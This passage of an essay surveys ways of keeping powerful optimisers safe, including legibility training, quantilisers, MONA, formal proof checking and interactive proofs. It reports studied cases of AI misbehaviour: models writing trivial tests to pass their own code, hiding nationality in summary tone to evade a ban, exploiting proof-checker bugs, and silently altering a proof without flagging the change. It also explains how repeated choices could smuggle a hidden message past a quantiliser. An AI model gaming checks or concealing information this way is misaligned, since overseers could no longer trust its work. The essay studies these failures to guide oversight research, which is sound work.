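1. To enforce the rule, somebody needs a test of whether people understand a plan.
2. The test is itself a judgement, and it sometimes passes a plan that people have misunderstood.
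3. The optimiser compares many plans, and many explanations of each, and proposes the highest-scoring plan that passes.
4. A plan that people misunderstand can score higher than any plan they understand, because a harm that nobody notices does not lower the score and may save money.
5. A strong enough search will therefore propose a plan that people have misunderstood but feel they understand.

The explanation rule is the most vulnerable, because its only test is whether the panel feels it has understood. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to explain in detail how they worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. They had been overconfident even though the devices had not been selected to make them so.

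Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the task. It is plausible for the water supply, because a plan that drains an underground reservoir without anyone noticing may well be cheaper than one that doesn't. It is false if the optimiser's score depends only on producing a proof that a computer can check, because misleading a human reader would not raise that score.

A stricter test would have the panel predict what the plan would do in situations the explanation did not cover, much as Schut and colleagues tested their grandmasters on new puzzles. A plan could not pass this test through persuasive writing alone. But if the plan has 10,000 effects, one of them disastrous, and an examiner asks about 100 chosen at random, the chance of asking about the disastrous one is 1 per cent. A plan that did slight harm everywhere would probably fail, so the search will favour plans whose harm is confined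 to a few places.

The panel could also ban kinds of harm as it discovers them. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls the difficulty with this the *nearest unblocked strategy* problem. When people rule out one bad strategy, a capable optimiser moves to the best one still allowed, which is often nearly the same as the banned one. For example, if the cheapest water plan neglects the pipes in districts where few residents complain, the panel can require equal maintenance everywhere. The next plan might maintain every pipe equally but use a lining that fails a year after the panel's forecast ends.

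A comprehensibility constraint doesn't require a list of harms, but its wording can still have gaps. If the panel must be able to understand each component within a day, the optimiser can divide its plan into 300 components that each take an afternoon, and the harm can come entirely from how they interact. If the panel must instead understand every effect of the whole plan, no plan will pass. A rule about effects must therefore specify which ones are important, and the optimiser can exploit that judgement too.

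### Training models to be legible

Developers can try to make the judge harder to fool before it evaluates a real plan. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a language model only to reach the right answer. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

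The researchers then trained two models against each other. A small *verifier* learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A much larger *prover* wrote solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convinced it. After each round the researchers trained a new verifier on data that included the latest solutions.

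Later verifiers generally took more training to fool. Those with about a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack after the first round, although the researchers stopped each attack at 8,000 training steps. People also found the helpful solutions easier to judge as training went on. The Decoder reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness. But the sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch in a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

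It also relied on an answer key, because the researchers had to know which solutions were wrong. They could not have an answer key for a plan that no human could have devised, though a judge made more robust by training on problems with known answers might also do better on problems without them.

Legible solutions were correct less often than those from the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the figures as 60 per cent for legible solutions and 80 per cent for the others. They trained one model, the solver, only to get the right answer, and another, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solution in a form that a verifier could check without changing the answer. The solver got 57.0 per cent of test problems right and the translated solutions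 56.9 per cent, while their version of the older method got 22.3 per cent. They suggest that the older method may have scored lower partly because their version of it could not reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

The translator has to reach the solver's answer but doesn't have to give the solver's reasons. This is harmless in arithmetic, where any valid solution will do. With the water supply, a clear argument for the recommended plan might omit the feature that made the optimiser choose it, which might be the one the panel would have objected to.

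### Thomas Midgley's refrigerant

The devisability rule instead shrinks the set of candidates. A team can produce only so many plans in five years, and if the panel could enforce the rule exactly, no amount of searching would add to that set. But the rule is hard to enforce. The panel could have a team work for five years and see what it produced, but then it would hardly need the optimiser. If the panel instead asks team members whether they could have thought of the plan, hindsight will bias their answers, since people who have seen a solution tend to overestimate how likely they were to find it themselves.

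Even perfect enforcement would not rule out disasters. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered in 1921 that adding a lead compound to petrol stops engines from knocking. At the end of the decade he and his colleagues developed chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants, to replace gases that were poisonous or flammable. In 1930 he showed an audience of chemists how safe the new gas was by breathing it in and blowing out a candle with it.

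The harm from leaded petrol was foreseeable. Doctors already knew lead was poisonous, workers making the additive died in 1924, and public health experts warned against it the following year. Companies still sold it for decades, so people may accept a harm even when it is comprehensible.

The refrigerant is a better example, because nobody foresaw the damage to the ozone layer until 1974. It would have passed all five rules. Midgley could explain it, and other chemists could follow the explanation and might have devised the gas themselves. It resembled ordinary industrial chemistry, and competent people approved every step. It was attractive mainly because it hardly reacted with anything. This stability made it safe in a kitchen but also let it last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light broke it up and released chlorine that destroyed ozone. An optimiser searching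 for the most stable refrigerant that chemists could understand would have selected for the same stability.

Understanding chlorofluorocarbons did help once chemists had found the damage to the ozone layer. They knew which products were responsible and what might replace them, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases down. If an optimiser had designed a whole economy around processes that nobody could follow, people might have noticed the ozone thinning without knowing what to stop.

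A rule that limits an optimiser to plans people could devise can therefore, at best, limit harm to roughly the rate at which people cause it. Harm may still exceed that rate, because an optimiser can propose plans much faster than people do, and it selects among them.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out how much selection can add to the human rate of harm. She proposed the *quantiliser*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as a compromise between a human and a maximiser of expected utility.

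The quantiliser starts from a baseline D, where D(a) is the probability that a person would take action a. It ranks the actions by expected utility, U(a), and goes down the list until their baseline probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q. It then picks one of these top actions at random, in proportion to how likely a person would be to take it. Its own probability of taking action a is

Q(a) = D(a)/q

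for actions above the cut-off and zero for those below it. The borderline action gets whatever probability is left. If q is 1, the quantiliser simply imitates people. As q approaches zero, it comes to choose the highest-scoring action that a person might conceivably take.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the key step of the proof. The actions down to and including the borderline one have a total baseline probability of at least q, so the borderline action's share cannot exceed D(a)/q either. Hence Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

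Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

The quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the human baseline. The proof holds for any harm function c, so the bound covers harms nobody has thought of, provided people seldom cause them.

Suppose engineers' plans for the water supply have a one-in-100,000 chance of poisoning the city. A 0.01-quantiliser picks from the top 1 per cent of these plans, so its chance of poisoning the city is at most one in 1,000. If q is one in a million, the formula gives a limit of 10, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. In the measure of optimisation power described earlier, a q-quantiliser can apply log₂(1/q) bits of selection, or about 6.6 bits when q is 0.01.

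A similar bound applies to taking the best of n human attempts, since n attempts are at most n times as likely as one to include a given action. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies how far to take this kind of selection with language models. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the amount of selection beyond which true quality starts to fall.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee has a higher expected score. A strategy that gave some action a probability greater than D(a)/q would break the guarantee if that action were the only harmful one. The best strategy therefore gives the top-ranked actions the full D(a)/q, as the quantiliser does.

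The guarantee weakens when the quantiliser makes many separate choices. If it makes ten choices with q = 0.1 each time, a particular sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times more likely than it would be for a person. This does no extra damage if the harms of each action add up, but actions that are harmless individually can be disastrous in combination. An AI that repeatedly chose between two equally ordinary wordings would at most double the probability of each, yet 1,000 such choices could encode any hidden message of 1,000 bits. Applying q once to the whole sequence avoids this, but requires knowing how likely people are to carry out whole plans.

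The guarantee also provides little assurance if ordinary human actions often do great harm offset by equally great benefits, because the quantiliser may multiply the harm and lose the benefits. Carey shows that if there is no limit on how good or bad an action's unstated effects can be, only straightforward imitation has a guaranteed minimum.

MIRI considered the objection that a system designed to accept good-enough results might build a maximiser to get them. It answered that people would rarely do this, so a quantiliser would rarely do it either. This answer is less reassuring now than it was in 2015, because people now routinely hand tasks over to AI agents.

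Carey also tested quantilisers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, in each of which the stated score differed from what the designer wanted. In pinball, for example, a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Systems trained to maximise the stated score exploited this difference in all three tasks, and the quantilisers did better by the designer's standard. However, a quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation in only one task, making a one-legged robot hop. Quantilisers did slightly worse than imitation in pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The pinball quantilisers had learned from a few hundred recorded games, so they only approximated the quantiliser in the proof.

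### When the baseline is a model of people

Nobody can write down the probability of every human action, so *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a model on what people do and using that model as the baseline. The KL penalty described earlier similarly keeps a language model close to an original model that was trained to predict human text.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why an imitation can be a much weaker safeguard than the people it imitates. Suppose a model is trained on years of people behaving well. One hypothesis is that they always behave well, and another is that they behave well until some new kind of event happens, then do whatever maximises a certain score. Both fit the data because the event has not happened yet. The second takes only a little longer to state, so an imitator that considers a wide range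 of hypotheses has to give it some probability. When the event does happen, an agent that must stay close to the imitator can therefore switch to maximising the score and still count as close.

The theorem bounds this KL divergence. The bound depends mainly on the length of the shortest programs that describe the score, the new event and a number that sets the target. It does not depend directly on the amount of human data. As the data grows, the simplest new events do appear in it and stop being new, but this happens extraordinarily slowly.

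The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that no computer could run, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. It had to stay within a fixed KL divergence from ordinary Mixtral over the whole conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned half the maximum reward. Under the looser of the two limits tested, it used most of the permitted divergence on the first few silences, after which ordinary Mixtral would also predict silence. An AI grader preferred ordinary Mixtral's teaching to the agent's in 89 per cent of comparisons.

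The tighter limit was 10 nats, which corresponds to behaviour about as rare as one conversation in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a shy student with repeated silence. The experiment showed an agent behaving unlike a human while staying formally close to a model of human behaviour. Nothing catastrophic happened, and the experiment did not test whether the best strategies for powerful agents are also simple.

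The proposed remedy is an imitator that considers every model of the humans that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability any of those models assigns. If one of the models is right, the imitator never overestimates how likely people are to take an action, so an agent that stays close to the imitator also stays close to people. In unfamiliar situations the plausible models disagree, and the imitator asks for help instead of acting. Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator efficiently.

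### Approving each step in advance

Researchers at Google DeepMind have developed the foresight rule into a training method. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest expected total of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward for this step, r₂ the reward for the next, and γ a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. An early action that earns nothing can therefore pay off if it makes a later reward easier to get. Under MONA, the agent maximises only

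r₁ + A₁,

where A₁ is an overseer's estimate of how much this action will help later on. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer can see the point of.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A grader rewarded tests for being correct but did not check how much they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests, such as a set that all had the same answer, and then a program that passed them without solving the problem. MONA trained the first step only for its own reward, which removed the incentive to make the second step easy. With MONA, the model earned less reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

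In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on the loans from its summaries. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same teacher's finances more doubtfully when the application called her English instead of Welsh. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

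MONA's protection disappeared when the overseer based approval on how well a frozen copy of the model scored after finishing the task. The model again learned to hide nationality in its summaries, this time for the frozen copy to use. The overseer must therefore judge whether a step looks sensible beforehand, without using the most informative evidence about a plan, its outcome.

How much this restricts the agent depends on how the overseer forms the estimate. In the strictest version, the overseer works out how they would finish the task themselves and approves only steps that would help them do so, which comes close to the devisability rule. In a looser version, which Farquhar and colleagues expect will often be right, the overseer only has to see why a step would be useful to a capable agent. An overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders might spot the hidden nationality,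 correctly predict a high reward, and so lead the overseer to approve the trick unknowingly.

Strong search can still defeat the foresight rule within a single step. The programming model could have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, and MONA would not have prevented it. The agent also has a reason to make each step look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps small enough for people to evaluate, which may mean very small steps for a strongly superhuman system. MONA only stops training from rewarding long-term schemes, and does not remove aims that a model already has.

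The experiments consisted of a simple grid world and two-step tasks with a modest model. In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the results hardly changed. That experiment therefore tested short-sighted training more than the quality of the overseer's approval.

### What the rules cost

Several of these rules would mean giving up moves like AlphaGo's one-in-10,000 move against Lee Sedol. A 0.01-quantiliser based on human play would choose that move at most 1 per cent of the time. Choosing it reliably would require a q of one in 10,000 or less, which would raise the limit on expected harm to at least 10,000 times the human level. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn.

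The devisability rule excludes ideas that people could not reach within time T, but it still allows the optimiser to work much faster than they could. An optimiser that did five years of a good team's work in an afternoon would be very valuable even if the team could have found every plan it produced. A longer T allows better plans but makes it harder to tell whether people could have devised them. Requiring explanations may sacrifice the least value if translation works outside arithmetic, but it also gives the weakest protection.

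Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems. They think developers should first improve their monitoring, because present systems can do only limited damage and people can usually find and correct their tricks. They expect MONA to become worth its drawbacks when that stops being true, or sooner for a safety property where even rare disguised failures would be intolerable. Cohen and colleagues want a major industry effort to build their cautious imitator, and accept that it would reach only "decently-superhuman performance".

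Yudkowsky's argument in *AGI Ruin* implies that these rules are too restrictive, since they would exclude any pivotal act. If Christiano is right that many smaller contributions would suffice instead, the world could give up the plans that are hardest to understand and still get most of the benefit. But a company that accepted such limits alone would lose ground to its rivals, so even developers who think the limits are worthwhile may not accept them unless the others do.

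## Bounding outcomes without understanding them

People who accept a checkable plan without understanding it have to trust the test and its *specification*, an exact statement of the property the test establishes. The strictest tests of this kind are computer-checked mathematical proofs, such as that of the four colour theorem.

### How a computer checks a proof

Every step of a *formal proof* applies a basic rule of logic to something already established. For example, "12 is even" follows by one rule from "every multiple of four is even" and "12 is a multiple of four". Most mathematicians who write formal proofs use the programming language Lean, in which a program called the *kernel* checks each step. An author may find the proof by any method, including guesswork, because the kernel checks only the finished proof.

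People used to write formal proofs by hand. One of them, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 person-years, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). AI has made the work much faster. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, runs to 129 pages. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that dozens of copies of Anthropic's model Claude, working under one researcher, wrote a complete formal proof in 11 days. It contains 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that two months later, 1,000 copies of a newer model wrote another formal proof in 28.7 hours with nobody directing them. They started with a list of milestones and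 47 results from the first proof, and their version was a seventh as long.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had been working on his own formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, checked Anthropic's first version without having to read it. According to his blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), he ran it through Lean on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores, which took nearly 20 times as long as checking Lean's entire mathematics library. He writes that the result tells mathematicians "essentially nothing" new about the theorem, since he was already 99.9 per cent sure that the proof was right.

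A second project did find errors in a published proof. The finite simple groups are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and a theorem classifies them all into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a formal proof of 43.1 million lines, which its staff and dozens of AI agents had produced in 24 days. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the work exposed many misprints, errors in tables and missing conditions in the published arguments, as well as 34 departures from the published record that were more noteworthy and that the team had to resolve. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Its published proof was wrong, though the theorem is true, as Cook (2026) notes in *The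 Unbalanced Group Theorem*, and the agents had to prove it another way.

### Bugs in the checker

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. The kernel had failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition, which made it possible to prove a contradiction, and from a contradiction anything can be proved. Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that a separately written checker would have caught the error, but an older version of that checker had a different bug, and the false proof got past both that version and the kernel. Lean's developers had a repair ready an hour after someone reported the fault.

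This is the strong search described in earlier sections, applied to a proof checker. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) report that the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had already benefited from another Lean bug in at least three of its claimed proofs. They expect models trained by reward to exploit any loophole that earns more reward.

Lean now comes with four additional proof checkers. One of them has its own formal proof, written by Claude under close human supervision, that it will never accept a contradiction. That proof assumes ordinary set theory is consistent, and a fault in the software that translates the checker into machine instructions could still let a false proof through. To guard against this, the developers had an AI rewrite the checker in a second programming language (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). A false proof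 would then have to exploit faults in two unrelated sets of tools.

Nobody can quantify the remaining risk, but people can concentrate their effort on a few checkers and use them for every proof. Each bug they fix makes all later checks more reliable. A panel that reads plans one at a time gets much less lasting benefit from catching a mistake.

### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel establishes only that a proof supports its formal statement. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless because nobody could prove the statement, but mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) takes as an example the theorem that a continuous curve over an interval,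 endpoints included, has a highest point. If the translator misorders the phrases, the formal version may become "for every point there is one at least as high". This is trivially true, because every point is as high as itself, and the kernel would accept a proof of it.

Such a mismatch occurred in November 2025, when an AI called Aristotle proved a formal version of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn and Buzzard, 2025), Buzzard first asked for someone to confirm that the statement was correct. Erdős had left out a key condition when he wrote the problem down. Without it, the problem followed from a known result, as Terence Tao pointed out in remarks quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*. Nobody had noticed until Aristotle solved this easier version within hours. The Lean statement also contained an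 unintended extra condition, but the proof did not use it.

That statement came from a Google DeepMind collection that now holds 7,559 formal statements. Experts review every contribution, yet *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that they have had to correct 291 statements that did not mean what their authors intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined about 10,000 statements, some of them duplicates, from collections used to test AI provers, and found 398 faults that a computer could confirm. In one problem, about the smallest period of a repeating sequence, the Lean version let zero count as a period. This made its conditions contradict each other, so any conclusion followed from them.

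AI reviewers do not reliably catch these mistakes. *AI4SLT* (2026) reports three false target statements that survived several rounds of an AI's review of its own work, until a person exposed them by constructing counterexamples.

A formal proof can cover less than readers assume. OpenAI's October release included 290 results with Lean code, and Buzzard reports that for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did. Understanding the statement of Axiom's theorem requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who has carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is evidence because a wrong definition would often leave a real group off the list, which would make the statement false and impossible to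 prove. But if the definitions were too loose, the theorem could be weaker than intended and still be true.

A formal proof also does not show that the explanation accompanying it is correct. In September 2026 OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean proof that the equations of fluid flow, with an outside force, can break down in finite time. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the two proofs differ. At one step, for example, the written proof requires control of four additional derivatives of a function, while the Lean proof requires five. The paper does not dispute the theorem, but the Lean proof does not show that the written argument is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen also gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to translate the argument into Lean. ChatGPT replaced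 the wrong factors with the right ones without flagging the change. Similarly, if an optimiser supplied a certified plan with a readable summary, the judge could trust the certificate and still be misled by the summary.

OpenAI took its main formal statement almost unchanged from the Google DeepMind collection, where other people had already written it. People judging an optimiser's plans would also be wise to use a specification that someone else wrote in advance, because an optimiser that writes its own can choose one that is easy to satisfy.

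### Why nobody has specified a good outcome

Mathematicians can correct a bad formal statement because they usually agree on what it should mean. Some requirements for a city's water supply are nearly as clear, such as keeping lead at every tap below ten micrograms per litre. "This plan is good for the city's people" is much harder to formalise. Whoever writes the specification must decide whether people not yet born count, how much illness a lower water bill is worth, and which risks people may accept on behalf of their neighbours. People disagree about all of these questions, and better notation would not resolve them.

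The author would also have to replace words such as "health" and "consent" with something a computer can test. Hospital admissions could stand in for health, but a plan might reduce admissions by making hospitals harder to reach. This is the Goodhart effect again, and a valid proof that admissions will fall would not rule it out.

A specification of a good outcome is also harder to test than the statements in the Google DeepMind collection. The collection's maintainers regularly have AI systems try to prove and disprove its statements. When a system succeeds unexpectedly, they check the result and usually find that the statement was wrong. People could test a specification of a good outcome by asking an optimiser for the strangest future that satisfies it. But they would find a fault only if they could tell that the future was bad, which they could not do with a siren world.

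Specifying particular harms is still useful. With a proof that a plan cannot put too much lead in the water, humans can bound that one harm even if they don't understand the rest of the plan.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of proof to AI systems that act in the world. In this approach, a *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. For the water supply, the proof might show that the chance of excess lead at any tap is below one in a million per year, without anyone needing to understand how the AI had designed the system. Dalrymple has directed a £59 million British government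 programme to develop the idea.

The main objection is that such a proof bounds only what happens in the model. Park (2026) supports machine-checkable claims but grants in *Automation Without Understanding* that a valid proof "can still rest on false premises". In 2005, for example, researchers proved that the procedure Wi-Fi devices use to agree on encryption keys was secure. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could replay one of the procedure's messages to make a device reinstall a key it was already using, and then decrypt some of the device's traffic. The proof was still valid, but its model did not include when a device installs a key.

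Search makes this problem worse, as it did when Urania found its useless narrow resonances. A model that engineers have tested on ordinary water systems may likewise be least reliable for the system the optimiser picks.

Supporters of the approach have two answers. One is to make the model conservative, for instance by requiring the proof to hold for any plausible rate of corrosion in the pipes. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) goes further by estimating harm from pessimistic hypotheses that the data have not ruled out. Its bound assumes that the true hypothesis is among those considered. A range of corrosion rates, for example, would not cover a chemical reaction that nobody had included. The other answer is to monitor the real system and switch to a safe fallback when it departs from the model's predictions. This works if a safe fallback exists and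 the measurements reveal the departure before it does serious damage.

The approach is most convincing for software and computer chips, because people build computers to behave like simple models. It is weakest for economies and ecosystems.

### Asking questions at random

A judge can sometimes test a stronger party by asking questions whose answers it could not know unless its claim were true. Suppose an expert says that two wines taste different, but you can't tell them apart. You toss a coin in secret, pour one of the wines according to the result and ask the expert which it is. If the wines taste the same, the expert can only guess and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is

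(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

or about one in a million. You would then have excellent evidence of a difference that you still cannot taste. The expert must not see the coin, and each toss must be independent of the others.

Computer scientists call a conversation like this an *interactive proof*. It can establish claims for which nobody knows a short written proof, such as the claim that no guest list satisfies all of a host's rules. In 1990 Lance Fortnow and three colleagues found a way for an all-powerful prover to convince a judge of this:

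1. The judge turns the rules into a formula that equals 1 for every list that obeys them and 0 for every other list. The claim is now that the formula adds up to zero over all 2¹⁰⁰ lists.
2. The prover gives a short formula for how the total depends on the first guest, and the judge checks that it agrees with the claimed total.
3. The judge replaces that guest with a random number from an enormous range, and the prover does the same for the next guest.
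4. After 100 rounds, the judge works out a single value of the original formula and compares it with the prover's last answer.

If the original claim is false, the prover must give a false formula to hide this. A false formula agrees with the true one at only a few numbers, so the judge's random choice almost always leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. This repeats until the last step, when the judge exposes the false claim. With fewer than 1,000 rules and a range of at least 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, the judge accepts a false claim less than once in 10²⁴ attempts. A computer can easily do the judge's part, but no known prover could do its part for 100 guests and arbitrary rules.

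Random questions work this well only when a false claim would fail many of them. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, discuss an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. If the schedule breaks one of 100 requirements, 20 random checks will miss the conflict 82 per cent of the time. The organiser would need 299 random checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5 per cent, and it would be quicker to check all 100 requirements once.

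Checking the product of two large tables of numbers, or matrices, is much easier than computing it. To check the claim that A times B equals C, the judge multiplies both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results. If even one entry in C is wrong, the results differ at least half the time. Interactive proofs depend on rewriting a claim so that a single falsehood affects many possible checks. Nobody knows how to do this for a claim that a plan will have no disastrous side effects.

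### When the person checking makes mistakes

In the classical theory the judge never slips. Zhang and colleagues allow a human judge to carry out a check wrongly and the AI to answer a fair question badly. In their procedure, the person accepts a claim after enough passed checks and rejects it after one failure. They prove two results:

- The chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen limit, whatever the AI says, provided that the person knows how often a check can pass a false claim and how often they make mistakes.
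- The chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all the rounds, of the chances that the AI answers adequately and the person checks correctly.

Suppose a false claim passes a correctly performed check half the time, the AI answers perfectly when a claim is true, and the person makes a mistake in 2 per cent of checks. In the worst case, every mistake falls on a check that would have exposed a false claim, so false claims pass 52 per cent of the time.

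| Checks | False claim accepted, no mistakes | False claim accepted, 2% mistakes | True claim accepted, 2% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | at most 3.8% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.10% | at most 0.14% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | at most 0.0002% | 67% |

If a person makes mistakes on 2 per cent of checks, the protection against false claims hardly weakens, but after 20 checks they wrongly reject a third of true claims. No number of checks would guarantee that they accept at most 1 per cent of false claims and at least 90 per cent of true ones, because the first target takes at least eight checks and the second allows at most five. If the person halved their error rate to 1 per cent, seven checks would meet both targets.

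Longer reviews also tire people and leave less effort for each check. But a small check is easier than a large one, and Zhang and colleagues identify conditions under which several small checks give a guarantee that one large check with the same total effort cannot. Their example assumes levels of difficulty and needs five random checks of a matrix product.

These calculations treat mistakes as slips that could happen in any round. A person may instead have a blind spot, such as not knowing that a speaker needs time to travel between two buildings. A schedule whose only conflict was of this kind would pass however many times the person checked it. The theorem covers this case only if the person's stated error rate already allows for it, and people seldom know their own blind spots. Zhang and colleagues have not measured human error rates. They used a second AI as the judge in their simulations,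 and the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

### Limiting how often things go wrong

If nobody can check an action in advance but people can see its results, they can still limit the average harm over many actions. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, do this with *conformal* methods, which adjust a system's caution in response to its observed errors. At each step an AI proposes several actions, including a safe default such as doing nothing. Weaker overseers score them all, and Δ is the total amount by which an action's scores differ from those of the default. The system takes the action with the highest value of

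U − λΔ,

where U is the AI's own rating and λ sets how cautious the system is. Someone then records the loss ℓ, from 0 for no harm to 1 for the worst, and the system updates its caution:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α).

Here α is the average loss that people will tolerate and η is the size of the adjustments. If α is 0.05, one full violation raises λ by 0.95η, and λ takes 19 harmless actions to return to its previous value.

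Adding up the adjustments over T steps gives

average loss = α + (λ_T − λ₀)/(ηT),

where λ₀ is the initial caution and λ_T the caution at the end. When λ is high enough, the system always chooses the default. If the default is harmless, λ cannot keep rising, so any excess over α shrinks towards zero as T grows. The argument doesn't require the AI to be honest or future situations to resemble past ones. In tests on software repairs and text adventure games, the rates of violations came close to their targets, even when the researchers had made the stronger AI adversarial.

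The guarantee requires somebody to observe every loss soon after the action. If a harm stays hidden, as the damage from chlorofluorocarbons did for decades, the system counts each harmful action as safe and becomes less cautious. The guarantee also requires a safe default, and during an epidemic even doing nothing is unsafe. It limits only the long-run average loss. With α at 0.05, it allows 500 full violations in 10,000 actions, and a plan that killed everyone would count as only one of them. The method suits a company that accepts thousands of small code changes, each of which it can undo. For a single irreversible decision, even a quantiliser's limit on expected harm is more useful, because it applies before anyone has acted.

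### Depending on proofs that nobody reads

Park's essay warns that people who use AI results without understanding them will become dependent on AI. Park argues that an AI that is usually right becomes indispensable, and institutions stop training people who could understand its work. When the AI fails or answers the wrong question, nobody can trace the fault. Park distinguishes a proof, which is a product, from understanding, which is a capacity that takes years of training to build and cannot be recovered from archived lectures.

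Park nevertheless wants AI systems to put the claims behind important decisions into a form that a machine can check, and argues that this would increase the need for mathematicians. When one team had an automated system formalise an AI's disproof of a conjecture by Erdős, the system filled gaps in Lean's library with placeholders that passed the software's checks but proved nothing. Another team completed the formalisation only by assuming the two deepest results it needed. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem includes much of the missing theory, so gaps in the library may soon matter less. But people still have to notice when a formal statement is empty or wrong.

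Most of Park's evidence concerns cuts to American mathematics funding, and it does not show that using AI has already weakened anyone's understanding. People safely depend on many things they don't understand, such as aircraft and anaesthetics, but some engineers and doctors understand these well enough to investigate when they fail. The danger Park describes arises when nobody with that understanding remains.

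People already delegate more than the proofs to AI. Claude wrote one of the checkers, AI agents wrote many of the definitions behind Axiom's theorem, and de Moura reports proposals for mathematical libraries of more than a billion lines. For a well-defined theorem, this may do little harm as long as a few people can still examine the statement and the checker. Outcomes in the world are harder to bound, because people have to understand what could go wrong before they can specify a limit on it. Adhikari's team could add a rule against short cavities only because they knew enough physics to recognise thermal noise.

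## Whether an outcome could be bad in a way nobody can explain

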